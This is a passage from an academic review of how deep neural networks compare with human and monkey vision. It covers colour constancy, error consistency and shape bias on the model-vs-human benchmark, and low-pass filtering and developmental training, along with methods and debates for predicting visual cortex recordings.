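Flachot, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022), in *Deep neural models for color classification and color constancy*, did this with a task that people also face. People see surface colours as fairly stable even though the light reaching the eye depends on the illumination as well as the surface, an ability called colour constancy. The team rendered objects in a simulated room under 279 natural illuminations. Each object had the colour of one of 1,600 Munsell chips, standard samples chosen to look about equally spaced in colour to human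 observers. The networks received simulated L, M and S cone responses and had to identify the chip.

The team mainly compared DeepCC, a plain network with three convolutional and two fully connected layers, with ResCC, a small residual network in which some connections skip layers. They tested both under four new illuminations. The table gives medians, except in the last row.

| | DeepCC | ResCC |
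|---|---|---|
| Correct chip | 75% | 85% |
| Correct chip or an immediate neighbour | 100% | 100% |
| Correct chip, coloured patches removed from the wall | 40% | 80% |
| Correct chip, object lit differently from the room | 0% | 0% |
| Best fit to the human arrangement of colours | 91% | 53% or less |

ResCC was better at identifying the exact chip, but both networks were far more accurate than random guessing among the 1,600 chips, which would succeed 0.06% of the time. Both failed when the room gave misleading information about the light on the object, so both had learned to use the surroundings. However, DeepCC relied heavily on six coloured patches on the back wall, while ResCC did almost as well without them. The networks performed similarly on the main test, so this difference became visible only when the team removed a cue.

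To compare the networks' internal arrangements of colours with the human one, the team measured how differently each layer responded to every pair of chips. They used these differences to position the chips in three dimensions, then rotated and scaled the positions to fit the chips' Munsell coordinates as closely as possible. In DeepCC, the variance explained rose from 63% in the first layer to 91% in the first fully connected layer. Training had not directly taught the network which chips were similar, because choosing a neighbouring chip counted as the same error as choosing a distant one.

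The raw cone responses already fitted the Munsell coordinates at 66%. DeepCC's first layer therefore added nothing to the resemblance, but its later layers did. In an untrained copy of DeepCC, the fit declined from layer to layer, so the improvement came from training. The best fit among the other networks, which included ResCC, VGG-11, MobileNet and ResNet-50, was 53%, below that of the raw cone responses. All of these networks identified chips more accurately than DeepCC, so a human-like arrangement is not necessary for this kind of colour constancy, as Flachot and colleagues also conclude.

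The networks' design seems to account for much of the difference, because all of them were trained on the same images and task. ResCC also fitted the human arrangement less well than DeepCC when both were untrained. But the measure favours networks that use few dimensions. In ResCC's last layer, three dimensions captured only 54% of the differences between chips, so a human-like arrangement could exist within a larger space and still score poorly. Skip connections may also not explain the difference between the two networks, because only DeepCC has large fully connected layers, and its best fit occurred in one of them. Adding skip connections to DeepCC and changing nothing else would test whether they are responsible.

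## Blurring the input to make a network's errors more human

A network can recognise as many photographs as people do and still fail on different ones. Comparing errors image by image is therefore a stricter test than comparing accuracy. The test also uses pictures of objects, which are closer to everyday vision than gratings and colour patches. On an influential test of this kind, a network trained to generate pictures at first had the most human-like errors. Another team then matched human errors more closely by blurring the input to an ordinary classifier.

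### Comparing errors image by image

The test, called model-vs-human, comes from *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021). It has 17 sets of altered images. Five contain sketches, outlines, silhouettes, photographs repainted in the style of a painting, and pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. The other 12 apply distortions such as blur, noise, reduced contrast or rotation, most at several strengths. In a darkened laboratory, 90 people made 85,120 judgements. Each image covered 3 degrees of the visual field and appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern. The person then chose one of 16 categories, such as dog or chair. The short exposure and the noise pattern limit the brain's feedback from later to earlier stages, a kind of feedback that ordinary networks lack.

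The pictures with conflicting cues measure shape bias. If a picture has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant, "cat" counts as a shape answer and "elephant" as a texture answer. Shape bias is the number of shape answers divided by the total number of shape and texture answers. A network that gives 600 shape answers, 200 texture answers and 480 other answers has a shape bias of 0.75. People average 0.96. Because the measure ignores other answers, a network that gave the shape answer for 30 pictures and an unrelated answer for the remaining 1,250 would score a perfect 1.

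Error consistency, which Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced for comparing people with networks, uses all 17 sets. It measures how often two observers are both right or both wrong about the same image, corrected for the agreement expected by chance. If their accuracies are a₁ and a₂, chance agreement is

p_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

and error consistency is Cohen's kappa,

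κ = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp)

where p_obs is the observed agreement. Suppose a person is right on 72% of the images and a network on 80%. By chance they would both be right on 0.72 × 0.80 = 57.6% of the images and both wrong on 0.28 × 0.20 = 5.6%, so p_exp is 0.632. If they actually agree on 74%, κ is (0.74 − 0.632)/0.368, or about 0.29. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means that they fail on exactly the same images.

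Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, give kappa a more intuitive meaning. For two equally accurate observers, κ would be 0.3 if one copied the other's result (right or wrong) on 30% of the images and was right or wrong independently on the rest. Unequal accuracies limit how high κ can go. In the example above, the two observers must disagree on at least 8% of the images, so κ cannot exceed 0.78.

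Estimates of kappa are also noisy. Klein and colleagues estimate that with 400 images, the 95% confidence interval for a single pair of observers is about 0.2 wide. When they reanalysed the 52 networks in the original benchmark, people still agreed with each other more than any network agreed with people, but many differences between networks were too small to be reliable. They recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer.

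### A picture generator with human-like errors

Most classifiers learn only to label images, whereas generative models learn to produce them. A theory going back to Hermann von Helmholtz holds that the brain also needs a model of how scenes produce images. In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) tested three text-to-image models: Imagen, Stable Diffusion and Parti.

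Imagen and Stable Diffusion are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. To use one as a classifier, the team added noise to a test image and had the model restore it once for each category, with a prompt such as "A bad photo of a dog". The model's answer was the category whose restored image came closest to the original. Parti can directly calculate how probable an image is given each prompt.

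Imagen had a shape bias of 0.99 and an error consistency with people of 0.31, the highest reported at the time. A version of CLIP and a very large vision transformer were next, both at 0.28. A lead of 0.03 is weak evidence that Imagen's errors are more human, because kappa, the measure of error consistency, is noisy.

Jaini and colleagues suspected that diffusion training makes a model rely on coarse patterns, because noise hides fine texture more than overall shape. Across 60 models, those that recognised blurred images better also tended to have a higher shape bias, with a correlation of 0.59. To test this, the team trained a ResNet-50 on images with diffusion-style noise and added the same noise during testing. Its shape bias rose from 0.21 to 0.78, and they concluded that diffusion-style training is a crucial factor in shape bias.

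The experiment explains shape bias better than human-like errors. The noisy ResNet-50's accuracy on the benchmark fell from 0.56 to 0.43, and its error consistency fell from 0.21 to 0.18. Shape bias and error consistency can therefore move in opposite directions. The team also cautioned that the generative models differed in size, training data, language component and input resolution.

### A blur in front of an ordinary classifier

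Input resolution mattered a great deal. The version of Imagen in the test accepts only images of 64 by 64 pixels, so the benchmark images had to be shrunk. An image that size can hold at most 32 cycles across its width, compared with 112 at the usual width of 224 pixels. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) asked whether the lost detail could explain Imagen's scores.

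They used a classifier from the OpenCLIP project, a vision transformer that had learned to match images with captions, without changing its weights. In one test they shrank each image to 64 by 64 pixels and enlarged it again. In another they applied a Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. The best case used a blur width, σ, of 2.5 pixels. The table also includes the results that Jaini and colleagues reported for Stable Diffusion and Parti.

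| | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, on average | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| Stable Diffusion | 0.26 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Parti | 0.23 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| OpenCLIP, original images | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| OpenCLIP, images shrunk to 64 pixels | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| OpenCLIP, blurred images | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| OpenCLIP, learned filter | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.73 |

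Blurring raised error consistency from 0.28 to 0.37, which halves the gap between Imagen's score and the human one. Accuracy fell by 6 percentage points, to the human average. Consistency improved on every type of distortion, and for almost every other network tested, including convolutional ones. With a slightly stronger blur and no retraining, a ResNet-101 reached a shape bias of 0.8, about the same as the ResNet-50 that Jaini and colleagues had retrained with noise. Beyond a certain strength, more blur kept raising shape bias but lowered error consistency. Filters that removed coarse patterns reduced both accuracy and consistency, so removing information does not always help.

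Wolff and colleagues conclude that the shrinking step largely explains Imagen's human-like scores. Their conclusion is convincing for error consistency, because the ordinary classifier scored higher than the generative one when both received images of 64 by 64 pixels. The scores are therefore not evidence for crediting generative training.

The explanation works less well for shape bias. Stable Diffusion received 512 by 512 pixel images and Parti received 256 by 256 pixel images, yet both had shape biases above 0.9. Both also recognised images containing only fine detail much better than Imagen did, so they had not simply lost that detail. Something else must have raised their shape bias, possibly generative training. Their error consistency was unremarkable, which again suggests that shape bias and human-like errors have partly separate causes.

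### Consistency at the expense of accuracy

A rough calculation suggests that the blur improved the score because of where the new errors fell, and not merely because the classifier's accuracy dropped to the human level. The calculation treats the benchmark as a single set of images on which people are right 72% of the time and the network 78%. The original κ of 0.28 then means that they agree on about 73% of the images. If the network lost 6 points of accuracy through errors scattered at random, agreement would fall to about 69% and κ to 0.24. With the blur, κ rose to 0.37, which corresponds to agreement on about 75%. The new errors must therefore have fallen mostly on images that people also got wrong. The change in behaviour was still small, since raw agreement rose by only about 2 percentage points.

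Accuracy and consistency still conflict at the upper end. A network that made no errors would have a κ of 0 with every person who made some, because it would agree with each of them no more often than chance predicts. Wolff and colleagues used the human answers to calculate the best possible combinations of accuracy and consistency. The highest possible consistency was 0.674, at an accuracy of 0.67, and any network more accurate than that must be less consistent.

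A network can agree with people more than people agree with each other if it makes only the errors they share. Suppose several people judge 100 images. All of them miss the same 10 images, and each also misses 10 others that nobody else misses. The κ between any two people is then 0.375. A network that missed only the 10 shared images would have a κ of 0.62 with each person. A score above the human average of 0.43 would therefore mean that the network matched what people have in common and lacked their individual errors, not that it was more human than a person.

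A more basic reason for the trade-off, according to Wolff and colleagues, is that a network more accurate than people probably uses information that people do not, so its errors should differ from theirs. If so, accuracy and human-likeness are separate goals, and engineers who want the most accurate classifier have no reason to add the blur.

### How well the blur matches human contrast sensitivity

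To find out whether a different filter would do better, Wolff and colleagues used training to set how much of each spatial frequency to keep. The resulting filter passed mainly low frequencies and raised error consistency slightly further, to 0.38. It had 12,544 adjustable values, more than there were images in the benchmark, and the team trained it on all the images, leaving none for a separate test. They limited overfitting by smoothing the filter and penalising large values, but 0.38 may still be too high an estimate for new images. The penalty may also have favoured a low-pass filter, because it pushes values towards zero when they have little effect on the score, and fine patterns carry little of a photograph's energy.

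The human CSF provides a better test because it was measured independently of the benchmark. Sensitivity depends on how quickly a pattern changes as well as on how fine it is. The luminance curve is band-pass for slow changes, but as the changes get faster, its peak moves to lower spatial frequencies until the curve becomes low-pass. A 200-millisecond flash contains both slow and fast changes, so the team combined the sensitivities to them using a formula that D. H. Kelly published in 1979. The resulting curve was close to a Gaussian filter. The best-fitting Gaussian had a σ of about 2.5 pixels, the width that had also given the highest error consistency. The fit gave more weight to low frequencies, where photographs have the most contrast, but other weightings gave a similar width.

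They then used the calculated CSF as the filter and obtained an error consistency of 0.365, statistically indistinguishable from the best Gaussian's. This is probably the study's strongest result, because they assumed a viewing size of 3 degrees to match how people in the benchmark saw the images, not to improve the score. The curve also came from detecting gratings, a different task from naming objects.

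The team thinks the filter gives the network roughly the image that reaches a person's visual cortex after processing by the eye and the first neural stages. But most of the contrast in a recognisable photograph is well above the detection threshold, where people see fine patterns at nearly their true strength (contrast constancy). If this also holds during a 200-millisecond glimpse, a filter based on thresholds removes too much fine contrast. The filter could then improve the score for another reason, perhaps because people in a hurry rely on coarse shape even when they can see finer detail.

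The interpretation also has to fit with earlier reports, such as the one by Akbarinia and colleagues, that networks already have human-like CSFs. Wolff and colleagues reply that those curves resemble human sensitivity with unlimited viewing time, so the network needs an extra filter to match a short exposure. If so, the best filter should change when people have more time. The team did not test this, because with longer exposures people move their eyes, make fewer errors, and make a larger share of those errors through inattention.

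The study provides little evidence on how colour compares with luminance, because most of the benchmark images are grey and the filter treated all three colour channels in the same way. An extension could use colour photographs and blur chroma more strongly than luma, as human sensitivity would suggest. If this raised error consistency above the level reached with equal blur, it would be the first sign that human-like colour sensitivity contributes to human-like errors. The study also contains no neural data, so it cannot show whether the blur makes a network's activity more like the brain's.

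### Which frequencies people and networks depend on

Critical-band masking is another way to find out which frequencies an observer uses. Experimenters add noise within a narrow range of frequencies and measure how much of it the observer tolerates. Observers tolerate less noise in the ranges they rely on more for recognition. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, applied the method to 14 people and 76 networks. Both groups sorted grey, low-contrast photographs into 16 categories. The noise occupied one of seven bands, each an octave wide, so its highest frequency was twice its lowest. For every band, the team found the amount of noise that reduced accuracy to 50%, then fitted a bell-shaped curve to the results.

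The human curve was 1 octave wide, so the highest frequency that strongly affected people was about twice the lowest. The networks' curves ranged from 2.3 octaves for a vision transformer, a ratio of about 5, to almost 6 octaves for a ResNet-50, a ratio of more than 60. Noise too coarse or too fine to bother people still disrupted the networks. The human figure is approximate because neighbouring bands were an octave apart, but this cannot account for such a large difference.

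At first sight this supports Wolff and colleagues, since a blur removes the fine patterns that affect networks and not people. The details fit less well. A Gaussian blur multiplies the contrast of a pattern with n cycles across a 224-pixel image by

exp[ −2π²σ² (n/224)² ]

A blur with σ at 2.5 pixels leaves half the contrast at 17 cycles per image, 15% at 28 and less than 0.1% at 56. According to Subramanian and colleagues, human sensitivity to the noise typically peaks between 28 and 56 cycles per image. So the blur that makes a network's errors most human removes most of the contrast in the range people seem to rely on most.

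Differences between the experiments may explain this. People in the masking study had unlimited time, so they could use finer detail than in a 200-millisecond glimpse. They also took part online, so their viewing distances varied. Subramanian and colleagues point out that noise and filtering can produce different results even in people. Filtering tests whether an observer can manage without certain frequencies, which is different from being able to ignore noise in them. The claim that the blur reproduces human frequency use remains uncertain until someone runs both tests on the same people with the same exposure time.

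The masking study also shows that correlations across networks can be misleading. Networks with narrower bands tended to have a higher shape bias, and band width alone explained 29% of the variation. But a narrow band cannot be the only cause of a high shape bias, because adversarial training has been linked to both a wider band and a higher shape bias. This training, which teaches a network to resist small changes calculated to fool it, widened the band of a ResNet-50, and Geirhos and colleagues had found that networks given more of it had a higher shape bias.

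### Training on an infant's view of the world

Blur can also be part of training. Newborns see poorly, and their vision improves over years. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, imitated this development when training a ResNet-50 and several other networks. The training images were blurred, low in contrast and almost grey at first, then gradually became normal, following measurements of human vision from birth to age 25. All the tests used normal, sharp images.

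A ResNet-50 with ordinary training on 1.5 million photographs had a shape bias of 0.34. Three versions of the developmental training raised it to between 0.70 and 0.90. On normal photographs, the version with 0.70 was also about 2 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary network, while a version with 0.83 was about 4 points less accurate. Shape bias rose less when the team shuffled the stages of development into a random order, so the order matters as well as the variety of images.

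To find out which ingredient was responsible, Lu and colleagues trained separate networks with different combinations:

| Ingredients in training | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| None | 0.34 |
| Acuity (blur) | 0.41 |
| Acuity and colour | 0.44 |
| Contrast sensitivity | 0.73 |
| All three | 0.85 |

Contrast sensitivity mattered most by a wide margin. Each figure comes from a single training run, but a gap of more than 0.3 is unlikely to be due to chance. The result is surprising because earlier work had concentrated on blur, and because colour, which develops along with the rest of human vision, contributed so little. But shape bias is a poor test of colour, since it only compares outlines with textures.

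The two main ingredients partly overlap in their effects. To simulate low contrast sensitivity, the program split each image into its spatial frequencies and deleted every component whose power was below a threshold, which fell as the simulated child grew older. In most photographs, the weak components are mainly the fine ones, so this step also removes a lot of fine detail. Unlike a blur, it keeps a strong fine component, such as a sharp and regular edge, and deletes a weak coarse one. Lu and colleagues argue that strong components carry an object's overall structure while weak ones mostly carry texture.

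The team also set the strength and duration of the two manipulations differently. They based the blur on measured acuity, which matures relatively quickly, but adjusted the starting contrast threshold and its rate of decline to obtain good combinations of shape bias and accuracy. A longer or stronger blur might have narrowed the gap. The experiment shows that this simulation of contrast development works better than this simulation of acuity development, but not that contrast sensitivity matters more than acuity in children.

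A high shape bias may also exaggerate how much a network uses shape. Lu and colleagues tested networks on scenes whose elements together form a hidden object, such as a cat made up of clouds. Training a ResNet-50 on photographs in artistic styles is known to raise shape bias, but the resulting network identified only 14% of the hidden shapes, compared with 9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The network with the strongest developmental training identified 36%, although its training was not designed for this test.

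### What changing the input can establish

The networks that Jaini and colleagues compared differed in many ways, including their design and training data, and any of these differences could have affected both blur tolerance and shape bias. The correlation between the two therefore can't establish that one causes the other. Wolff and colleagues kept the network, weights and images the same and changed only the detail in the input, so the filter must have caused the rise in error consistency.

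However, blurring the input shows only that fine detail makes a classifier's errors less human, not that people make their errors because they lack that detail. Testing the claim about people would require showing them the blurred images. If early vision already discards what the blur removes, people who see the blurred images for 200 milliseconds should do almost as well as with the originals and fail on the same ones. If their accuracy dropped noticeably, the blur would be removing information they normally use.

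The filter also leaves the classifier's weights unchanged, so any differences between the network's internal operations and the brain's remain. In a person, the lens, the cones and several stages of neurons all contribute to the loss of fine detail, which varies with viewing time and light level. The experiment replaces all of these with a single fixed calculation. The filter may summarise their combined effect fairly well under one set of conditions, but it does not model how they work.

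Even if a network and humans made exactly the same errors, they might use different mechanisms. When Geirhos and colleagues introduced error consistency, they called similar errors a necessary but not a sufficient condition for similar strategies. They gave the example of two sorting programs, Quicksort and Mergesort, which always produce the same sorted list by different steps. One could tell the programs apart by stopping both halfway and looking at the partly sorted lists, but not by comparing the finished lists.

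## Predicting recordings from the visual cortex

A network and a brain could give the same answers through different intermediate steps, just as Quicksort and Mergesort produce the same sorted list through different half-sorted ones. To look for such differences, researchers present the same images to both and compare their internal activity. Some recordings come from electrodes in monkeys' brains. Others come from people, through functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen, or through EEG and MEG, which pick up electrical and magnetic signals outside the head. Most of this work concerns the ventral stream, the series of brain areas that leads from V1 through V2 and V4 to the inferotemporal cortex (IT), where neurons respond to complex features of objects.

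Trained networks predict these recordings better than older hand-built models did, and many researchers take this as evidence that the networks process images as the brain does. However, a network's channels do not correspond one to one with neurons, so the experimenter needs a rule for relating them, and that rule affects the result.

### Fitting a network to each neuron

The most common rule is linear prediction. For each neuron, the experimenter looks for a weighted sum of the features in one network layer that reproduces the neuron's responses. If z(x) is the list of features for image x, the predicted response is

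ŷ(x) = w · z(x) + b

Ridge regression chooses the weights w and the constant b that minimise

Σ [ y(x) − ŷ(x) ]² + α |w|²

Here y(x) is the neuron's actual response, and the sum runs over the images used for fitting. The second term penalises large weights. Without it, a layer with more features than images could usually fit any set of responses perfectly, including pure noise. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual responses to images not used for fitting.

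Even a perfect model would not reach a correlation of 1, because a neuron responds slightly differently each time the same image appears. Suppose its average response varies between images with variance S, and its response to one image varies between repeats with variance N. The highest correlation that any model can expect with an average over k repeats is the noise ceiling:

r_max = √[ S / (S + N/k) ]

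With S = 1 and N = 3, the ceiling is 0.5 for a single presentation and 0.89 for the average of 12 presentations. Researchers usually divide the raw correlation by the ceiling, so a raw correlation of 0.6 with that average becomes a score of 0.67.

The fitted weights are a readout, like the classifiers in the contrast tests, so the score again depends on the readout as well as the network. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, compared more than 600 networks with eight sets of recordings from monkeys and people. For most of the comparisons they reduced each layer to 30,000 random mixtures of its features, yet the smallest set of recordings had only 121 images for fitting and 14 for testing. Fitting the weights on more images improved the scores more than any other change they tried. They also replaced the weighted sum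 with a more flexible readout, fitted to several subjects together. With the same network, this raised the score on one set of monkey recordings from 0.80 to 0.85.

### Comparing tables of differences

Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, avoids fitting weights. It starts from the pattern of activity that each image produces in a system. For every pair of images i and j, one calculates how different the two patterns are, usually as

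D(i, j) = 1 − correlation between pattern i and pattern j

This gives one table of differences for the network and another for the brain. The score is the rank correlation between the two tables, which is high if the pairs that differ most in the network also differ most in the brain.

A small example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose one system responds only to an object's redness and another only to its elongation (length divided by width). For pictures of a tomato, a cherry, a cucumber and a green bean, the redness values are 9, 8, 3 and 1, and the elongation values are 1, 1.1, 5 and 12. Each system produces a single number per picture, so the difference between two pictures' values can replace the correlation distance.

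| Pair | Difference in redness (rank) | Difference in elongation (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato and cherry | 1 (1) | 0.1 (1) |
| Cucumber and bean | 2 (2) | 7 (4) |
| Cherry and cucumber | 5 (3) | 3.9 (2) |
| Tomato and cucumber | 6 (4) | 4 (3) |
| Cherry and bean | 7 (5) | 10.9 (5) |
| Tomato and bean | 8 (6) | 11 (6) |

For n pairs without ties, the rank correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/[n(n² − 1)], where d is the difference between the two ranks of a pair. Here Σd² is 0 + 4 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 6, so the score is 1 − 36/210, or 0.83. The two systems share no cue, but they score highly because the red things in this collection happen to be round and the green things long.

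Replacing the cherry with a lime (redness 1, elongation 1.2) and the bean with a red chilli (redness 8, elongation 8) breaks the coincidence and lowers the score to −0.49. Marin Dujmović and colleagues have examined confounds of this kind in similarity analysis. Such confounds are common in photographs. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) point out in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* that the faces in a widely used set of test images tend to share colour and texture as well as shape.

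Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares two sets of features directly. Let X be a table with one row per image and one column per network feature, and Y the same for neurons. After subtracting each column's average,

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖ )

where ‖ ‖ means the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The numerator is large if many network features vary together with many neurons, and the denominator corrects for the overall size of the responses. When each system has a single feature, CKA equals the squared correlation between them. It is 0.86 for the first four objects and 0.06 after the replacement, so CKA is open to the same confound.

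Linear prediction can also be misled by correlated cues. Red things in the first collection tend to be round, so redness predicts elongation well, with a negative weight. Testing on held-out images from the same collection does not help, because they have the same correlation. Only images that separate the two cues can reveal that the systems differ.

### Which networks predict which areas

The modern claim goes back to 2014, when Yamins and colleagues reported that networks trained to recognise objects predicted the responses of IT neurons much better than earlier models. Models that recognised objects better also predicted the responses better, which suggested that object recognition shapes the ventral stream. In 2018, Schrimpf and colleagues introduced Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks networks by how well they make such predictions. According to *Perceptual misalignment of texture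 representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026), it combines scores for V1, V2, V4 and IT with scores for behaviour in object recognition.

Gokce and colleagues repeated the comparison on a much larger scale. They trained or collected networks that differed in design, size and amount of training, and chose the best layer for each brain area without using the test images. The table gives the correlation, across networks trained on ImageNet, between how accurately a network names objects and how well it predicts the responses of neurons in monkeys.

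| Images shown to the monkeys | V1 | V2 | V4 | IT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 135 textures and noise patterns | 0.38 | 0.53 | – | – |
| 3,200 rendered objects | – | – | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| 22,248 photographs | 0.62 | – | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The last row is the fairest comparison between areas, because the images were the same for all three. A network's recognition ability matters more for predicting IT than for predicting V1. We would expect this if V1 mainly registers edges, colours and spatial frequencies, which a network can learn to detect long before it recognises objects reliably.

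Different networks also did best at the two ends of the stream. In a separate comparison of a few selected models, a ResNet-152 with adversarial training scored highest on the recordings dominated by early areas. Qwen3-VL-2B, a language model that accepts images, scored highest on the fMRI and MEG recordings, which give more weight to later areas. But the models' overall scores were close, and the models differed in training data, design and task. The ranking may also depend on the species. *Cross-Species RSA Reveals Conserved Early Visual Alignment but Divergent Higher-Area Rankings* (2026) compared networks trained with different learning rules and found that human fMRI and macaque recordings gave consistent results for early areas but different network rankings for higher ones.

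With enough training, the differences between designs mostly disappeared. CORnet-S, a convolutional network with feedback loops modelled on the brain, did well after very little training, when vision transformers were still far behind, but some transformers overtook it with more training. Gokce and colleagues also trained networks on the brain recordings. For a small vision transformer, this raised the average score only from 0.529 to 0.535 and lowered recognition accuracy from 78.3% to 76.9%.

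### When better recognition stopped helping

An early analysis found a correlation of 0.92 between networks' ImageNet accuracy and their ability to predict IT recordings, although the link was already weaker among the best networks. In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) tested newer networks on three sets of IT recordings from Brain-Score and found that the most accurate ones had become worse at predicting neurons.

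They then tested 135 networks on recordings from two other monkeys, which had viewed high-resolution colour photographs. Each photograph appeared many times at slightly different positions, so they could map which parts of it activated a neuron. The trade-off appeared again. A small ConvNeXt with an ImageNet accuracy of 74.3% predicted the neurons' responses as well as a large ResNet with 84.9%. The large network's best-fitting units responded strongly to the background, while the neurons responded to faces, other objects and things that usually accompany faces.

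To find out whether training or design was at fault, the team trained six networks not only to name objects but also to rely on the parts of the image that people had found informative in an online game. These networks predicted the neurons' responses significantly better than any of the others, so much of the problem seems to come from training. But the neural data were maps of where in a photograph a neuron responds. A network that has learned to ignore backgrounds will predict such maps better even if it uses different features of the object than the neuron does. The data also covered only 14 photographs per monkey, and the neurons came from regions that respond especially to faces.

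Gokce and colleagues found positive correlations between accuracy and prediction in every area they examined. Among ImageNet networks with an accuracy of at least 40%, the correlation was still 0.67. Their result and that of Linsley and colleagues can both hold if prediction improves quickly at first and then levels off or declines, because the two studies covered different ranges of accuracy. Gokce and colleagues trained networks on as few as 565 images and as many as 1.4 million, so many were poor at recognition, whereas Linsley and colleagues studied finished networks near the top of the range. Gokce and colleagues did find a levelling off, but the curve they fitted to the amount of training can only rise towards a plateau, so it could not have shown a decline.

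### Replacing the brain with a known network

Nobody knows the brain's full wiring, so there is normally no way to check whether the highest-scoring network is the one most similar to the brain. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) replaced the brain with a known network so that they could check. They recorded 3,000 units from each layer of this target network and tested which of six candidate networks best predicted the units' responses. One candidate had the same design as the target, usually with different random starting weights. The others included plain convolutional networks, CORnet-S and a vision transformer.

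The conditions were much easier than in a real experiment. The target had no noise, the correct design was always among the candidates, and 3,000 units is far more than electrodes usually capture. Linear prediction still picked the wrong design for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. For example, when the target was ResNet18, CORnet-S sometimes ranked first. CORnet-S has feedback loops and ResNet18 does not, so if the target had been a brain, researchers might have wrongly concluded that it used them. CKA chose correctly for the targets tested, but some wrong candidates scored almost as high.

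Han and colleagues measured how clearly a method singled out the right design with an identifiability index:

index = (score of the correct design − average score of the others) / (sum of the two)

If the correct design scores 0.8 and the others average 0.7, the index is 0.1/1.5, or about 0.07. The index was lowest when the test images were textures and noise, even for early layers. Brain-Score used those images for V1 and V2, the areas most relevant to colour and spatial frequency. Photographs and rendered objects gave a higher index. The texture images were well suited to their original purpose of finding out how V2 differs from V1, but that does not make them a good general test of networks.

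The broader question of whether the target used convolution or a transformer's attention operation was even harder to answer. The team compared 12 convolutional networks with 14 transformers, none identical to the target. For many layers, the two groups' scores did not differ significantly. With real recordings, the scores of quite different networks had a standard deviation of only 0.016 for IT and about 0.02 for V2 and V4. Changing the readout raised one of Gokce and colleagues' scores by more than twice that amount. The data and methods differ, but the comparison suggests that small score differences between networks are weak evidence of how a brain works.

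V1 was an exception. The three best networks for V1 clearly outperformed the rest, and all three belonged to the VOneNet family, whose first stage is based on known properties of V1 neurons. Networks with the right mechanism can therefore score higher on a benchmark if the other candidates lack it. The score alone would not have been enough to identify which of the built-in properties mattered.

The absolute size of a score is also hard to interpret, because some systems are easier to predict than others. AlexNet predicted monkey neurons about as well as it predicted a second AlexNet with different starting weights, even though the second network shares its architecture and the brain does not. A score of 0.6 therefore does not mean that a network shares 60% of the brain's operations.

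*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) reports a similar problem in a simulated zebrafish. The researchers built the fish's visual circuit themselves, then used an automated search to find models of its activity. The search found models that were very accurate on ordinary test data but failed on new kinds of stimuli, because they had learned statistical shortcuts. When the researchers gave the search information about the circuit's structure, it found the right mechanism. This suggests that studies of real brains should combine recordings with anatomy and test models on stimuli unlike those used to fit them.

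### The argument over benchmarks

Bowers and colleagues consider such rankings the wrong kind of evidence. They distinguish prediction-based experiments, which score a model across a large and varied set of images, from controlled experiments, which change one property and measure the effect. In one of Brain-Score's main datasets, the objects vary in size, position and orientation. An experimenter could test whether each change affects a network and a monkey in the same way, but Brain-Score averages over all of them. It also averages over the 17 image sets of the model-vs-human test, although several of those sets were designed to separate shape from texture.

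Bowers and colleagues borrow an example from Guest and Martin (2021) that makes the same point as the two sorting programs. A digital clock can perfectly predict what a mechanical clock will show without containing gears. They therefore want models of vision to explain the results of psychological experiments, and argue that current networks explain almost none. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) states the general principle that agreement counts for little if the test was very unlikely to expose a false claim, which is also why hue cancellation was uninformative.

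The article appeared with 29 commentaries. In one of them, *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language*, Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023) reply that networks can express many different hypotheses about vision, so the failure of particular networks does not refute the whole approach. They also stress that a network, unlike a psychological theory, performs the task and makes a prediction for any image, whether a photograph or a laboratory pattern. The first point is a good answer to the charge that networks have failed as a class. But by the same reasoning, one network's high score does not support the class either, and Han and colleagues' experiment casts doubt on how much it supports even that network.

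*Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023) accepts much of the criticism. According to this reply, networks often reach human accuracy through strategies unlike people's, and the problem is getting worse as networks become larger and more accurate. The reply proposes changing what networks learn from and how they learn, which fits the results of Linsley and colleagues. *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice* (2023) agrees that a successful model must explain hypothesis-driven experiments, but adds that it must also explain observational data.

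In *A deep new look at color*, de Vries, Flachot and colleagues (2023) argue that Bowers and colleagues misrepresent current research on colour perception and blame networks for shortcomings that researchers are already addressing. Some colour studies do meet the standard Bowers and colleagues set. For example, Flachot and colleagues removed coloured patches from a simulated room, although they compared networks only with each other. Showing which network is closer to human vision would require the same manipulation with people or neurons.

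The two sides disagree more about the value of a high benchmark score before any experiments are done than about the experiments themselves. When models differ widely in how well they predict recordings, as Yamins and colleagues' networks did from the older models, a ranking can eliminate the poor ones. Today's networks have nearly the same scores, so ranking them can do little more than produce a shortlist.

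### Colour and spatial frequency in the recordings

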